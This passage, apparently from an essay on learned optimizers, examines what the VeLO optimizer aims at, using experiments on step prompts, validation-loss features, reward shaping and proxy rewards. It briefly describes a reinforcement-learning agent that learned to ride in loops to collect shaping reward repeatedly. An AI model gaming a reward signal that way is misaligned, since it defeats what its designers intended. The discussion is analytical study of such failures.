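VeLO's practice gradients were also sometimes inaccurate. According to Metz and colleagues, the program delayed the gradients of 5% of the practice tasks by one to eight steps, so VeLO received gradients for weights it had already changed. In another 8% of the tasks, the program estimated the gradient from a few random shifts of the weights. The score was still the final training loss. A rule that copied each gradient would probably have scored worse than one that used the gradients as imperfect evidence of where the loss was lower.

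### Replacing the loss

Suppose gradient descent with α = 0.1 is at x = 1 and the loss is ½x². The gradient is 1, and the rule moves x down to 0.9. If the user replaces the loss with ½(x − 3)² before this step, the gradient is −2, and the same rule moves x up to 1.2. α and its history are unchanged. If the rule had ½x² as a permanent aim, it would keep moving x towards zero. So if it has an aim, the aim must be something like "lower whichever loss supplies the gradients".

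The VeLO team replaced a loss in this way when VeLO was training language models with 100 million parameters. Many runs diverged because the signals inside the network grew without limit. The team added to the loss a small penalty on large weights, which changed the gradients VeLO received. VeLO's meta-loss had not included this penalty. Training became stable, and with small batches VeLO then did better than a hand-designed optimizer with a tuned learning rate.

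However, the updates can take time to change. VeLO's averages of past gradients retain 90%, 99% or 99.9% of their previous value at each step. If a gradient of constant size reverses its sign, these averages keep the old sign for another 6, 68 and 692 steps, respectively. An optimizer that relied on the slowest average would keep reducing the old loss for hundreds of steps. VeLO could learn to rely on the faster ones, but its practice runs did little to encourage this, because the loss function stayed the same throughout each run.

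Replacing a loss with 100 times that loss does not change which weights are best, but gradient descent then takes steps 100 times as long and may diverge. VeLO should be affected much less, because it rescales the inputs for each weight and converts the loss into features that do not depend on its scale. Its LSTM does still receive the logarithm of the gradients' size. In this respect, VeLO fits the description "looks for the weights with the lowest loss" better than gradient descent does.

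None of this distinguishes the inner loss from the meta-loss as the optimizer's possible objective. VeLO's meta-training scored each practice run by that run's own inner loss, so a rule that aimed at a low final loss for its present network would also change its updates when the loss changed. The argument from replacement rules out a fixed target, such as the loss of one particular practice task. To distinguish the other candidates, we need optimizers whose meta-training score differs from the loss they receive.

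### Losses that were not in meta-training

VeLO mostly does well on unfamiliar tasks. Its practice tasks included no speech data, but on one speech-recognition benchmark it reached a lower training loss than all 20 trials of tuned Adam. It trained models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs about as well as a hand-designed optimizer with 1,000 tuning trials. It also matched a tuned Adam on a network that learns to play 46 Atari games from recorded play. Metz and colleagues estimate that it works well on 90–95% of the tasks they tried.

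VeLO did not do well on every task. On a graph network that predicts molecular properties, it came out near the middle of the Adam trials. In a simulated walking task with gradients estimated from random shifts, a four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. When the team used VeLO to meta-train another optimizer with the same design, meta-training quickly diverged.

Success on new losses is weaker evidence of an aim than it may appear. For a small update u, subtracted from the weights φ, the new loss is approximately

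ℓ(φ − u) ≈ ℓ(φ) − g · u

where g · u is the sum over all weights of the gradient times the update. The loss falls whenever this sum is positive and the update is small enough. A rule with this property lowers every smooth loss, including losses that no one has yet invented, because the gradient contains the necessary information about each of them. Gradient descent has the property by construction.

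The transfer rules out the explanation that VeLO got its results by memorizing good weights for its practice tasks. But to find out what a rule aims at, we have to look at cases where a step that lowers the loss now is poor by some other measure.

### Which inner loss?

"The loss of this task" can mean several quantities:

| Reading | When it should be low | On what data |
|---|---|---|
| Batch loss | After the next step | The batch just drawn |
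| Current training loss | After the next step | All the training data |
| Final training loss | At the announced last step | All the training data |
| Final loss on new data | At the announced last step | Data not used in training |

Even the first two can require very different updates. Suppose a network has a single weight x, and each batch is one number b, equally likely to be 1 or −1. The loss of a batch is ½(x − b)², so the training loss is the average over both values, ½x² + ½, which has its minimum of 0.5 at x = 0. Gradient descent with α = 1 sets x to b at every step, which makes the loss of that batch zero but the training loss 1, twice its minimum.

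With α = 0.5, x still jumps around, and the training loss averages 0.667. If the learning rate then falls to 1/4, 1/5 and so on down to 1/13, the average drops to 0.538 within ten steps, because shorter steps reduce the jumping that kept the loss up. There is no reason to delay shortening the steps in this example, but there often is in a real network, because long steps make progress along flat directions, as Wu and colleagues' schedules showed.

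### VeLO before the announced end

To see how VeLO uses the step prompt, Metz and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with announced lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. For both classifiers, the loss dropped sharply just before the announced end. The loss in the 1,000-step run therefore dropped when the 10,000-step run on the same task still had about 9,000 steps left.

An optimizer that always chose the lowest current loss would treat the two runs alike at step 1,000. VeLO's updates could have produced the drop in both runs but did so only in the shorter one, as one would expect if VeLO aims for a low loss at the announced step.

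On some tasks, many optimizers bring the training loss close to zero, and VeLO looks slower than they do. Metz and colleagues explain that it has "no incentive" to reach a low loss early, because meta-training scored only the final loss. These tasks are good evidence that VeLO does not pursue a low current loss, even as a secondary aim. An optimizer that aimed mainly for a low final loss and slightly for low losses before it would get close to zero early on these tasks, since doing so would not make the final loss worse. "Incentive" here refers to how the meta-training runs were scored, not to anything that happens during use.

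The late drop also has a simple mechanical explanation. VeLO's step sizes rise quickly at the start of a run, fall, then grow slowly, and fall again near the end. Many hand-designed schedules do something similar. A cosine schedule, for example, sets the learning rate at step t of T to

α(t) = ½ · α₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

which falls from α₀ to zero at the announced end. Adam with this schedule also treats step 1,000 of 1,000 differently from step 1,000 of 10,000. The final loss therefore predicts VeLO's updates better than the current loss does, but a rule needs only a clock and a suitable schedule to behave like this.

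### VeLO after the announced end

If VeLO aims at a low loss at the announced step, what should it do once that step has passed? Metz and colleagues tested this on 620 tasks with 20,000 training steps each. They split the steps between two VeLO runs, at a point drawn at random around step 10,000, and tried four ways of starting the second run from the weights that the first had reached:

| Method | Optimizer's memory | Step counter | Announced length | Result |
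|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continuation | Kept | Continues past the end | First run only | Worst in 52% of the experiments |
| Full reset | Erased | Starts at zero | Second run only | Second worst overall |
| Reset steps | Kept | Starts at zero | Second run only | Best of the four in 25% |
| Increased steps | Kept | Continues | Both runs together | Best of the four in 49% |

They also trained every task in a single run with all 20,000 steps announced from the start. This gave the lowest final loss in 38% of the experiments, more often than any other method. But in a direct comparison, it beat the increased-steps method, which corrects the announcement halfway through, only 54% of the time. An optimizer that aims to reduce the final loss should benefit from being given the true length at the start, and VeLO benefited only slightly.

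With naive continuation, the loss tended to rise slowly. This is a failure if the optimizer aims at a lower loss now. The other reading doesn't apply here, because the announced step has already passed. The failure is unsurprising given how VeLO receives the time, which is through nine features of the form tanh(10 · (t/T − s)), where s ranges from 0.03 to 1.1. During meta-training t never exceeded T, so the feature with s = 1.1 never rose above −0.76. When a run announced as 8,000 steps continues to step 20,000, all nine features are close to 1, a combination that VeLO never received during meta-training.

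After a full reset, the loss often jumped at once and then recovered slowly and incompletely. An optimizer aiming at the final loss could accept a temporary rise to reach a lower loss later, but here the final losses were usually poor as well. The jump more likely happened because every practice run began with random weights. When its memory is empty and its clock is at zero, the optimizer will probably make the large early updates that suit random weights, even if the weights are already good.

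The team saw the same jump when they trained a small image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for the next 12,000. The result was better than continuing with Adam, but worse than training with VeLO for 12,000 steps from random weights, so the 8,000 steps with Adam had made the final result worse.

These experiments don't show that VeLO pursues some third quantity instead. The formula for the average final loss weights each history h by P(h), which is zero for a history that never occurs in meta-training. Meta-training therefore doesn't favor good updates over bad ones after such a history, and the updates VeLO makes there are a by-product of what it learned from other histories. An optimizer that aims at a low final loss can still make bad updates after an unfamiliar history, so we can't tell from those updates alone what it aims at.

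VeLO also did badly in very long runs on another graph network, which predicts the chemical properties of materials. With 46,000 steps, it did better than the usual optimizer did with 184,000. But when the announced length was 200,000 steps or more, VeLO's final loss was worse than with fewer steps. A competent optimizer that aims at a low final loss would never do worse with extra steps, because it can leave them unused. VeLO could not handle runs this long, so we again learn about a limit of its ability but can't tell what it aims at.

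### A shorter step prompt

Announcing a smaller number of steps than the available time allows is a milder test, because all the readings stay within their usual range until the announced end. Rezk and colleagues estimated how many steps VeLO could complete in the time allowed by a public benchmark, and then gave it either that number or 75% of it. The final training losses, averaged over three trials, were these:

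| Workload | Full prompt | 75% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.0862 ± 0.0072 | 0.1445 ± 0.0016 |
| Reconstruction of medical scans | 0.2737 ± 0.0032 | 0.2763 ± 0.0013 |
| Prediction of clicks on advertisements | 0.1232 ± 0.0004 | 0.1236 ± 0.0002 |
| Prediction of molecular properties | 0.0164 ± 0.0004 | 0.0180 ± 0.0006 |

The shorter prompt gave a higher final loss on all four workloads, but the difference is clear on only two. On the medical scans and the advertisements, it is within the spread of the trials. The prompt would not affect an optimizer that lowered the loss as fast as it could at every step.

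Rezk and colleagues also measured the time until the training loss or accuracy reached a fixed target. On the advertising data, VeLO reached the target after 6,088 seconds with the shorter prompt and missed it with the full one. But on the molecular data, it reached the target after 13,215 seconds with the full prompt and missed it with the shorter one. They conclude that a short prompt makes VeLO converge faster but possibly to a worse result. One would expect this if VeLO's updates aimed at a low loss at the step announced in the prompt.

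However, the advertising result is fragile. The target was a loss of 0.12215, and the average final loss was above it with either prompt. The successful runs must have dipped below the target without staying there, so noise may have contributed. In a second comparison with a slightly easier target, both prompts succeeded, the shorter one after 4,057 steps and the full one after 5,252. The paper also does not make clear whether the runs with the shorter prompt stopped at the announced step. If they continued, their last quarter took place under the conditions in which naive continuation failed.

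In the same experiments, VeLO behaved more like an optimizer for the final training loss than for the final loss on new data, which also agrees with its meta-loss. On image classification, the full prompt led to a lower training loss than the shorter one but a higher validation loss, 1.54 compared with 1.38. Given more steps, VeLO overfit the training data.

### Scored on one loss, supplied with another

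With VeLO, the score and the supplied loss are both training losses, so they can differ only in when they are measured. In a 2019 experiment, Metz and colleagues separated the two further by scoring some optimizers on validation loss while supplying all of them with gradients of the training loss.

The optimizers were small networks with about 1,000 meta-parameters. Their practice tasks came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team set aside 300 of its classes for testing and drew the practice tasks from the other 700, ten classes at a time. On 100 test tasks, the team compared the learned optimizers with a version of Adam that had eight settings, including penalties on large weights. They chose these settings from more than 2,000 combinations, separately for training and test loss. Each learned optimizer beat Adam on most tasks, measured by the kind of loss it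 had been scored on. The optimizer scored on validation loss also generalized better than the one scored on training loss when they trained a deeper network on handwritten digits.

If both optimizers pursued only the loss they were given, we would expect them to differ in how well they reduced it, but we wouldn't expect one to end with a higher training loss and a lower test loss than the other. The inner loss alone therefore can't explain the difference between them. But this doesn't mean that the second optimizer pursues the validation loss, which it never receives.

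A related experiment shows how such a rule could work. In *Using Learned Optimizers to Make Models Robust to Input Noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan, Shlens and colleagues (2019) meta-trained an optimizer to produce image classifiers that still work on noisy images, without adding the noise to the classifiers' training data. When meta-training scored the classifiers on images with Gaussian noise, they handled such noise better than classifiers trained with Adam, including at other strengths. When the score covered a wider range of image corruptions, the classifiers improved on only about half of the kinds held out of meta-training.

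In a linear model, we can calculate what a rule has to do to achieve this. Take one weight w, an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. The training loss is ½(w − 1)², with its minimum at w = 1. If random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ is added to the input, the expected loss becomes

½(w − 1)² + ½σ²w²

because the noise is multiplied by w. For σ = 0.5, the minimum is at w = 0.8. An update rule can get there without any noisy data. It only has to add a quarter of the weight to the gradient, U = α · (g + ¼w), and this sum is zero exactly at w = 0.8.

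This rule is better described as pursuing the training loss plus a fixed penalty on large weights than as pursuing the loss on whatever noisy data the network will receive. It receives the gradient of the training loss but moves away from the minimum of that loss if it starts there. Its updates exactly follow the gradient of the noisy loss with σ = 0.5. If the user's inputs will have noise with σ = 1, the best weight is 0.5, but the rule still ends at 0.8 because none of its inputs indicate how much noise to expect.

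The validation-scored optimizers could work in a similar way, since they receive the weights as well as the gradients and can keep the weights from fitting the training data too closely. Metz and colleagues did not analyze how these optimizers work, leaving that for later. Whatever the mechanism, the preference for weights that do well on new data comes from the meta-parameters, while the information about the current task comes from the gradients. The loss that best describes the updates includes contributions from both.

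Comparisons between learned optimizers have to account for the loss each was meta-trained to reduce. In one of the VeLO paper's aggregate comparisons, VeLO was on average 7.1 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and the same team's 2020 optimizer was 3.4 times as fast. But the tests used training loss, and the 2020 optimizer had been meta-trained to reduce validation loss. Metz and colleagues also tried to build an optimizer that takes the user's choice between such targets as an input, but they had trouble meta-training it.

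### Rules without a given loss

Some learned rules are given no loss to reduce. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan, Cheung and colleagues (2018) meta-trained a rule that changes a network's weights using unlabelled data. After a run, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's outputs, using a few labelled examples, and scored the rule by how well the classifier worked. The rule also produced useful outputs in networks of other widths and depths, and a rule meta-trained on image data transferred to a text task.

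One could still look for a loss that the updates happen to lower. An older, hand-designed rule shows what to expect from such a search. Erkki Oja's rule of 1982 adjusts the weights of a single artificial neuron to its inputs. If the neuron has two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variances 2 and 1, the average change in its two weights is proportional to

A = 2a − (2a² + b²) · a
B = b − (2a² + b²) · b

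where a and b are the weights. As long as a does not start at zero and the steps are small, a ends at 1 or −1 and b at zero, so that the neuron responds only to the input that varies more. Yet A and B are not the gradient of any function, because the derivative of A with respect to b is −2ab and that of B with respect to a is −4ab. The rule does not descend any loss in the way gradient descend does, but some quantities still improve throughout. The ratio of a² to b² rises at every small step, for instance.

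An observer can propose an objective for a rule like this and check whether the updates improve it. Often more than one objective will pass, since any quantity that increases with a²/b² rises whenever that ratio does. With VeLO, the user's loss is a natural first choice because its gradient is an input. The unsupervised rule has no such first choice, and the classifier's later performance, which the score measured, is at least as natural a candidate as the ratio.

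A more recent case has an inner loss, but the learned rule determines it. Oh, Farquhar, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, meta-trained a rule for agents that learn from rewards. An agent's network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and several further predictions whose meaning the researchers did not fix in advance. A second network, the learned rule, receives these outputs along with the rewards and produces a target for each output. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. Meta-training adjusted the rule so that agents in many environments collected more reward. The resulting rule did better than existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games outside its meta-training.

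In one sense this agent has an ordinary inner loss, the distance between its outputs and the targets. But the rule sets the targets, so it could reduce this distance to zero immediately by setting each target equal to the agent's current output. The agent would then never learn anything, and meta-training would discard the rule because its agents collected little reward. The distance is thus a means by which the rule changes the agent. The environment supplies the reward, so if "the quantity the optimizer is given" still refers to anything here, it refers to the reward of the present environment, for which the rule receives values but no ready-made gradient.

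## Signals of training progress as the target

VeLO could be aiming to keep its progress signal favorable rather than to reach a low loss. Achieving one usually achieves the other, because a loss that keeps falling generally ends up low. The exceptions are when the loss falls steadily but only slightly, or when the signal comes from different data.

### How VeLO measures progress

At each step, the program updates ten running averages of the training loss. Each average keeps a fraction exp(−1/k) of its previous value, where k is a time span in steps, so a loss from k steps ago has about 37% of the weight of the latest one. The program also stores the lowest value each average has reached. It then compares averages and minima from pairs of time spans, and scales the results so that about −1 means the loss is falling and 1 means it is diverging.

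The scaling removes the size of the loss, so these features don't distinguish a loss of 2 from a loss of 200. For example, with a simpler formula than VeLO's, a fast average of 1.8 and a slow average of 2.0 give a relative difference of (1.8 − 2.0)/2.0 = −0.1, and averages of 180 and 200 give the same result. Once the averages have settled, the features are near 0 whether the network has reached the lowest possible loss or is stuck far above it.

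The features can also differ from one another. Metz and colleagues plotted four of them for a small language model. The feature with the shortest time span fluctuated around 0 because the loss was noisy. One with a longer span was negative until about step 5,000, where the loss levelled off, and one of the longest stayed near −1 throughout. So "a good reading" could refer to several different quantities. An optimizer that aimed at the last of these features would have had nothing left to improve in that run.

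The loss features describe the loss of the whole network, so they cannot indicate which way to move any particular weight. The direction has to come mainly from the gradients. But through the LSTM, the loss features can affect how far VeLO moves the weights and how it combines the gradients.

VeLO's other progress signal, the fraction of the run completed, is not a plausible target because it advances by the same amount whatever update VeLO makes. VeLO still uses it as information, as Rezk and colleagues found when they changed the step prompt.

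### Supplying the validation loss instead

Metz and colleagues expected the loss features to help VeLO detect divergence and adjust its step sizes. To test this, they trained an image classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units in two ways. The gradients came from the training loss in both cases, but the loss features came from the training loss in one and the validation loss in the other.

The losses looked similar until the network began to overfit, meaning that its training loss kept falling while its validation loss rose. VeLO kept lowering the training loss when given its usual features, but it took smaller steps and seemed to overfit less when the features were computed from the validation loss. This surprised Metz and colleagues, since meta-training had not involved any validation loss. They believe that the smaller steps slowed learning and therefore overfitting.

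The experiment is good evidence that the loss features influence VeLO's updates, because nothing else in the setup differed, but it covers only one task. The team did not report a version with invented loss values, which would have shown whether any bad reading has this effect, or one with the steps shortened by hand.

VeLO doesn't necessarily pursue whatever loss the user supplies as a reading, and a simple rule shows why. Suppose a single weight x starts at 1, with training loss ½x² and validation loss ½(x − 0.4)². The rule is gradient descent on the training loss with α = 0.2, but it halves α whenever the loss reading has risen since the previous step.

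If the reading is the training loss, it never rises, x goes to 0, and the validation loss ends at 0.080. If the reading is the validation loss, it starts to rise at the fifth step, when x moves past 0.4. The rule then halves α repeatedly, x stops near 0.27, and the validation loss ends at 0.009. The rule overfits much less in this case, but it has no aim concerning the validation loss, and x stops only because the steps become too small.

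A rule that aimed for a low or falling validation loss would have turned back towards 0.4, which it could have done by reversing its steps. Metz and colleagues describe slower overfitting, not a return to an earlier, better state. Shorter steps explain this somewhat better than such an aim does, but VeLO may also never have learned to reverse, since moving up the gradient would rarely have helped in its practice runs.

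### Target, evidence or habit

At least three explanations fit the experiment. First, VeLO may aim at a good reading and shorten its steps to keep the reading from getting worse. Second, it may aim at a low final training loss and use the reading as evidence. In meta-training, a rising reading meant that the training loss really was rising, often because the steps were too long, so shorter steps were a sensible response. VeLO would then be acting on misleading evidence when the reading is the validation loss. Third, it may have no aim and only shorten its steps out of habit when the trend worsens, like the rule that halves α.

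The running coach example shows the difference between treating a measurement as evidence and treating it as a target. A coach who uses the sports watch as evidence stops trusting it when the strap is loose, but one who only wants a high score has no reason to tighten a loose strap that raises it.

Researchers could test the explanations by falsifying the reading while leaving the gradients correct:

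| False reading | If the reading is the target | If it is evidence about the loss | If there is only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a rise, whatever the updates | VeLO tries to restore the trend, perhaps in several ways | VeLO shortens its steps, but less if the gradients show that training is going well | VeLO shortens its steps by the usual amount |
| Shows a fall while the loss diverges | VeLO continues as before | VeLO continues until the gradients reveal the problem | VeLO continues unless large gradients trigger another habit |
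| Can improve only if the final loss gets worse | VeLO improves the reading | VeLO ignores the reading once other inputs contradict it | VeLO changes its step length and improves the reading only by accident |

The last test is the most informative because it is the only one in which an optimizer that aimed to improve the loss reading would have to give up something else. One could run it by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss reading but not to the gradients. An optimizer with that aim would have to discover that smaller weights improve the reading. If VeLO did not discover this, it might lack the aim, or it might have the aim but lack the ability to pursue it.

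It is harder to tell whether an optimizer uses the loss reading as evidence or responds to it out of habit. During VeLO's meta-training, the reading always came from the real training loss, so VeLO had little reason to learn when the reading might be wrong. An optimizer that used the reading as evidence could therefore rely fully on a false one and behave just like an optimizer with a habit. The difference is also one of degree, because a habit that depends on enough other inputs, such as the clock and the size of the gradients, amounts to using the reading as evidence.

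### When progress and the final loss are the same aim

Whether an aim at progress conflicts with an aim at a low final loss depends on how one measures progress. Let progress at step t be the decrease in the loss, ℓ(t−1) − ℓ(t), which is negative when the loss rises. Over a whole run, the decreases add up to

[ℓ(0) − ℓ(1)] + [ℓ(1) − ℓ(2)] + … + [ℓ(N−1) − ℓ(N)] = ℓ(0) − ℓ(N)

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The initial weights determine ℓ(0) before the optimizer makes any update. Maximizing total progress therefore requires the same updates as minimizing the final loss.

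This holds only for the total decrease. An optimizer that maximizes each decrease without regard to later ones is minimizing the loss after the next step. This greedy strategy did badly in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

It also fails if early progress counts for more. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The decrease at step t then has the weight γ^(t−1), and the sum becomes

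ℓ(0) − γ^(N−1) · ℓ(N) − (1 − γ) · [ℓ(1) + γℓ(2) + … + γ^(N−2) · ℓ(N−1)]

The intermediate losses no longer cancel, because each has weight γ^t in one decrease and γ^(t−1) in the other. A high loss early in the run now lowers the total, as it would under an average-loss score. With γ = 1 only the final loss matters, and with γ = 0 only the loss after the first step does.

Three runs of four steps show the effect:

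| Run | ℓ(0) | ℓ(1) | ℓ(2) | ℓ(3) | ℓ(4) | Total decrease | Discounted total, γ = 0.8 | Steps with a falling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6.80 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5.13 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 4 |

Run B has the lower final loss and the greater total decrease, but A has the greater discounted total because most of its progress comes at the first step. The ranking by discounted total reverses at a discount factor of about 0.93. An optimizer aiming for discounted progress would prefer A, and one aiming for a low final loss would prefer B.

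Run C matters more for VeLO, whose features show the direction of the trend but only partly its strength. In the extreme case, a reading is −1 for any fall, however small. C then scores as well as B and better than A, although it hardly trains the network. An optimizer that aimed at such a reading could do best by spreading a small improvement over the whole run.

The limit at −1 in VeLO's features makes a large improvement count no more than a small one, so maximizing the progress they measure is not the same as minimizing the final loss. Ignoring the scale of the loss does not cause this problem. The decrease in the logarithm of the loss, log ℓ(t−1) − log ℓ(t), also stays the same if the loss is multiplied by 100, but its total is log ℓ(0) − log ℓ(N), and within a single run with a positive loss, maximizing that total is the same as minimizing the final loss.

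An optimizer that tried to keep the loss falling for as long as possible could be slow to reach a low loss on easy tasks, as VeLO is. But where possible, it would avoid the mid-run plateaus and rises in loss that Metz and colleagues accepted when they chose the final loss as the score. This is only weak evidence against a good trend reading being VeLO's aim, because VeLO may not always have been able to keep the loss falling.

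### Rewards for progress

Reinforcement learning has a well-developed theory of when rewarding progress changes the aim. If an agent's main reward comes only at the end of a long task, designers often add smaller rewards as it moves from state to state, a practice called *reward shaping*. This went wrong in a 1998 experiment, where an agent rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

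Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Additional rewards of this form do not change which policies are best. Rewards of any other form may change them, unless one assumes more about the environment. In the bicycle experiment, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no equivalent penalty for riding away.

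If the state is the network being trained and the potential is its negative loss, the additional reward at step t is ℓ(t−1) − γℓ(t). This looks almost like the decrease in the loss, but the small difference makes the intermediate losses cancel again. With discounting, the rewards for a run add up to

ℓ(0) − γ^N · ℓ(N)

For γ = 0.8 the total is 8.77 for run A and 9.18 for run B, so B does better, as it does on the final loss. This measure rewards even steps that achieve nothing. When the loss in run A stays at 3, the reward is 3 − 0.8 · 3 = 0.6. Similarly, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem's guarantee concerns the total, so a series of positive rewards is not in itself evidence of progress.

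In reinforcement learning, the remaining term γ^N · ℓ(N) is a defect because shaping is meant to leave the main reward's best policies unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that these policies can change if finite episodes end in states with arbitrary potentials. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in all final states, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as necessary to guarantee that the best policies stay the same. For an optimizer with no other reward, this remedy would remove the aim, because the total would be ℓ(0) for every run, whether or not the network learned anything.

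### Progress as a meta-loss

Progress can also be the score in meta-training. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, meta-trained recurrent networks to find the lowest point of an unknown function f. At each step, the network proposes a point x(t) and receives the function's value there, but no gradient. One of the meta-losses was *observed improvement*, the sum over all steps of

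min{ f(x(t)) − [lowest value found before step t], 0 }

A step that finds a new lowest value contributes minus the size of the improvement, and any other step contributes zero. From the second point onwards, these terms add up to the lowest value found in the whole search minus the first value. The intermediate values cancel as they do in the total decrease, but with the lowest value so far in place of the current loss.

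Chen and colleagues compared observed improvement with the sum of all the function values as meta-training objectives. They judged the optimizers by the lowest value found, and those meta-trained on observed improvement did better. In a one-dimensional example, the optimizer meta-trained on the sum explored less and often missed the lowest point, while the one meta-trained on observed improvement kept exploring late in the search. The sum penalizes every poor point, even if trying it was a sensible way to learn about the function. Because observed improvement doesn't add this penalty, it was closer here to what the researchers wanted than the sum of the losses was.

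*Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization* (TV, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) argued for a more direct score. For practice functions whose best value is known, it added up the *regret*, the gap between that value and the best found so far, and reported better results than with observed improvement. The paper's versions of both scores give later steps more weight, so an optimizer scored on improvement can gain by delaying it. If the weight at step t is 1/0.8^t, an improvement of 8 counts as 10 at the first step and 19.5 at the fourth. Regret does not reward delay, because finding the best value earlier reduces the gap at more steps.

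These optimizers were selected using a measure of progress, whereas VeLO was meta-trained on the final loss and received the loss trend only as an input. Meta-training could still, in principle, have produced an optimizer that aims at the trend, if doing so was a good way for a limited update rule to reach a low final loss.

### Why a limited learner can do better with a proxy

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the fitness function, which evaluates an agent's whole life, from the reward function, which the agent learns to increase during that life. For a given agent and distribution of environments, the *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness, and it can differ from the fitness function.

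In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between lives. Fitness increased by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly affect fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 10% per step. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action leads to. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the rewards they gave for the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

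Many of them led to higher fitness than the best reward function based on fitness events alone. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the difference between −0.05 and −0.01 mattered most. This difference is a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, and average fitness was highest at exactly this penalty. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. But the proxy helped only within a narrow range, since some reward functions made being free of thirst so rewarding that the agents ate too little.

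A Q-learning agent has to discover from experience that drinking makes eating possible, and a reward for drinking gives it useful feedback much sooner. An agent that already understood its environment could work this out without the reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, states more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by the same researchers, adds that a designer can therefore benefit from giving such an agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

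VeLO is in a similar position. Early in a long run, a small network can hardly predict the final loss from the weights and gradients, but the trend in the loss is available immediately. An optimizer that uses a clock to help keep the loss falling might well score better in meta-training than one that predicts the final loss badly. So if VeLO's target were a proxy, that would not mean meta-training had failed.

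However, this shows only that meta-training could produce such a target. The agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments used a learning method designed to increase reward, so they pursued whatever reward function the search selected. VeLO has no comparable built-in process for changing its updates to improve the loss features. Its LSTM receives those features as inputs, like the averages of past gradients, and it would take further evidence to show that the LSTM had learned to treat them as something to improve.

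### When a proxy counts as the target

In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, food was inside boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food immediately, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did during that time could increase its fitness. The best reward function still favored the moment when a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared. While there was no food, they pursued a proxy, opening boxes, which was useful to their designers only as a means of getting food.

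Showing that VeLO aims at a good reading in this sense first requires showing that the reading affects its updates. The experiment with the validation loss showed this for one task. But this effect is not enough to establish an aim, since a thermostat's reading also affects the heating, and the simple rule that halves α passes the same test.

The updates would also have to favor a good reading over a low final loss when the two conflict. The conflict should occur on tasks and at run lengths that VeLO handles well, because otherwise a bad update could just as easily come from unfamiliar inputs, as when VeLO continued past its announced last step. The experiment with the validation loss did create a conflict, since smaller steps worked against a low training loss. But it did so by supplying a false reading, which VeLO had not been trained on.

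A fixed response to the reading would not show that VeLO targets it either. If VeLO usually improved the reading by shortening its steps, researchers could arrange a run in which shorter steps made the reading worse and longer steps improved it. An optimizer that targets the reading should switch to longer steps during that run, provided it can learn from the effects of its own updates, while one with only a fixed response would keep shortening them.

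Finally, the preference for a good reading would have to persist when VeLO's other inputs show that the reading no longer tracks the loss. An optimizer that uses the reading only as evidence should then stop responding to it. This test only works if the optimizer has learned to recognize a false reading, and VeLO probably has not. One could meta-train a new optimizer on practice runs in which the loss reading is sometimes false and the gradients make this detectable, still scoring every run by its true final loss. If that optimizer ignored false readings, it would be using the reading as evidence. But this would not settle whether VeLO aims at the reading, because the additional practice could have removed such an aim from the new optimizer.

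## What the optimizer was selected to do

Some philosophers of biology would identify VeLO's target with its proper function, which depends on its history rather than on its updates. The history of a learned optimizer is unusually well documented, because its makers wrote the selection procedure themselves. But one history can fit several descriptions of the target, and an optimizer may have a target in this sense without pursuing it.

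### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the term "proper function" in 1984. Roughly, as Millikan (2021) summarizes the idea in *Biofunctions*, an item with a proper function is a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier items that had an effect that helps explain why the lineage survived. That effect must also have led items with the relevant trait to win out over items without it. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, because its ancestors spread by doing so. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) argues that definitions that leave out history deal badly with items that cannot perform their function.

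The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's narrower definition of function, which covers the parts of organisms. By this definition, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favor the underlying genes.

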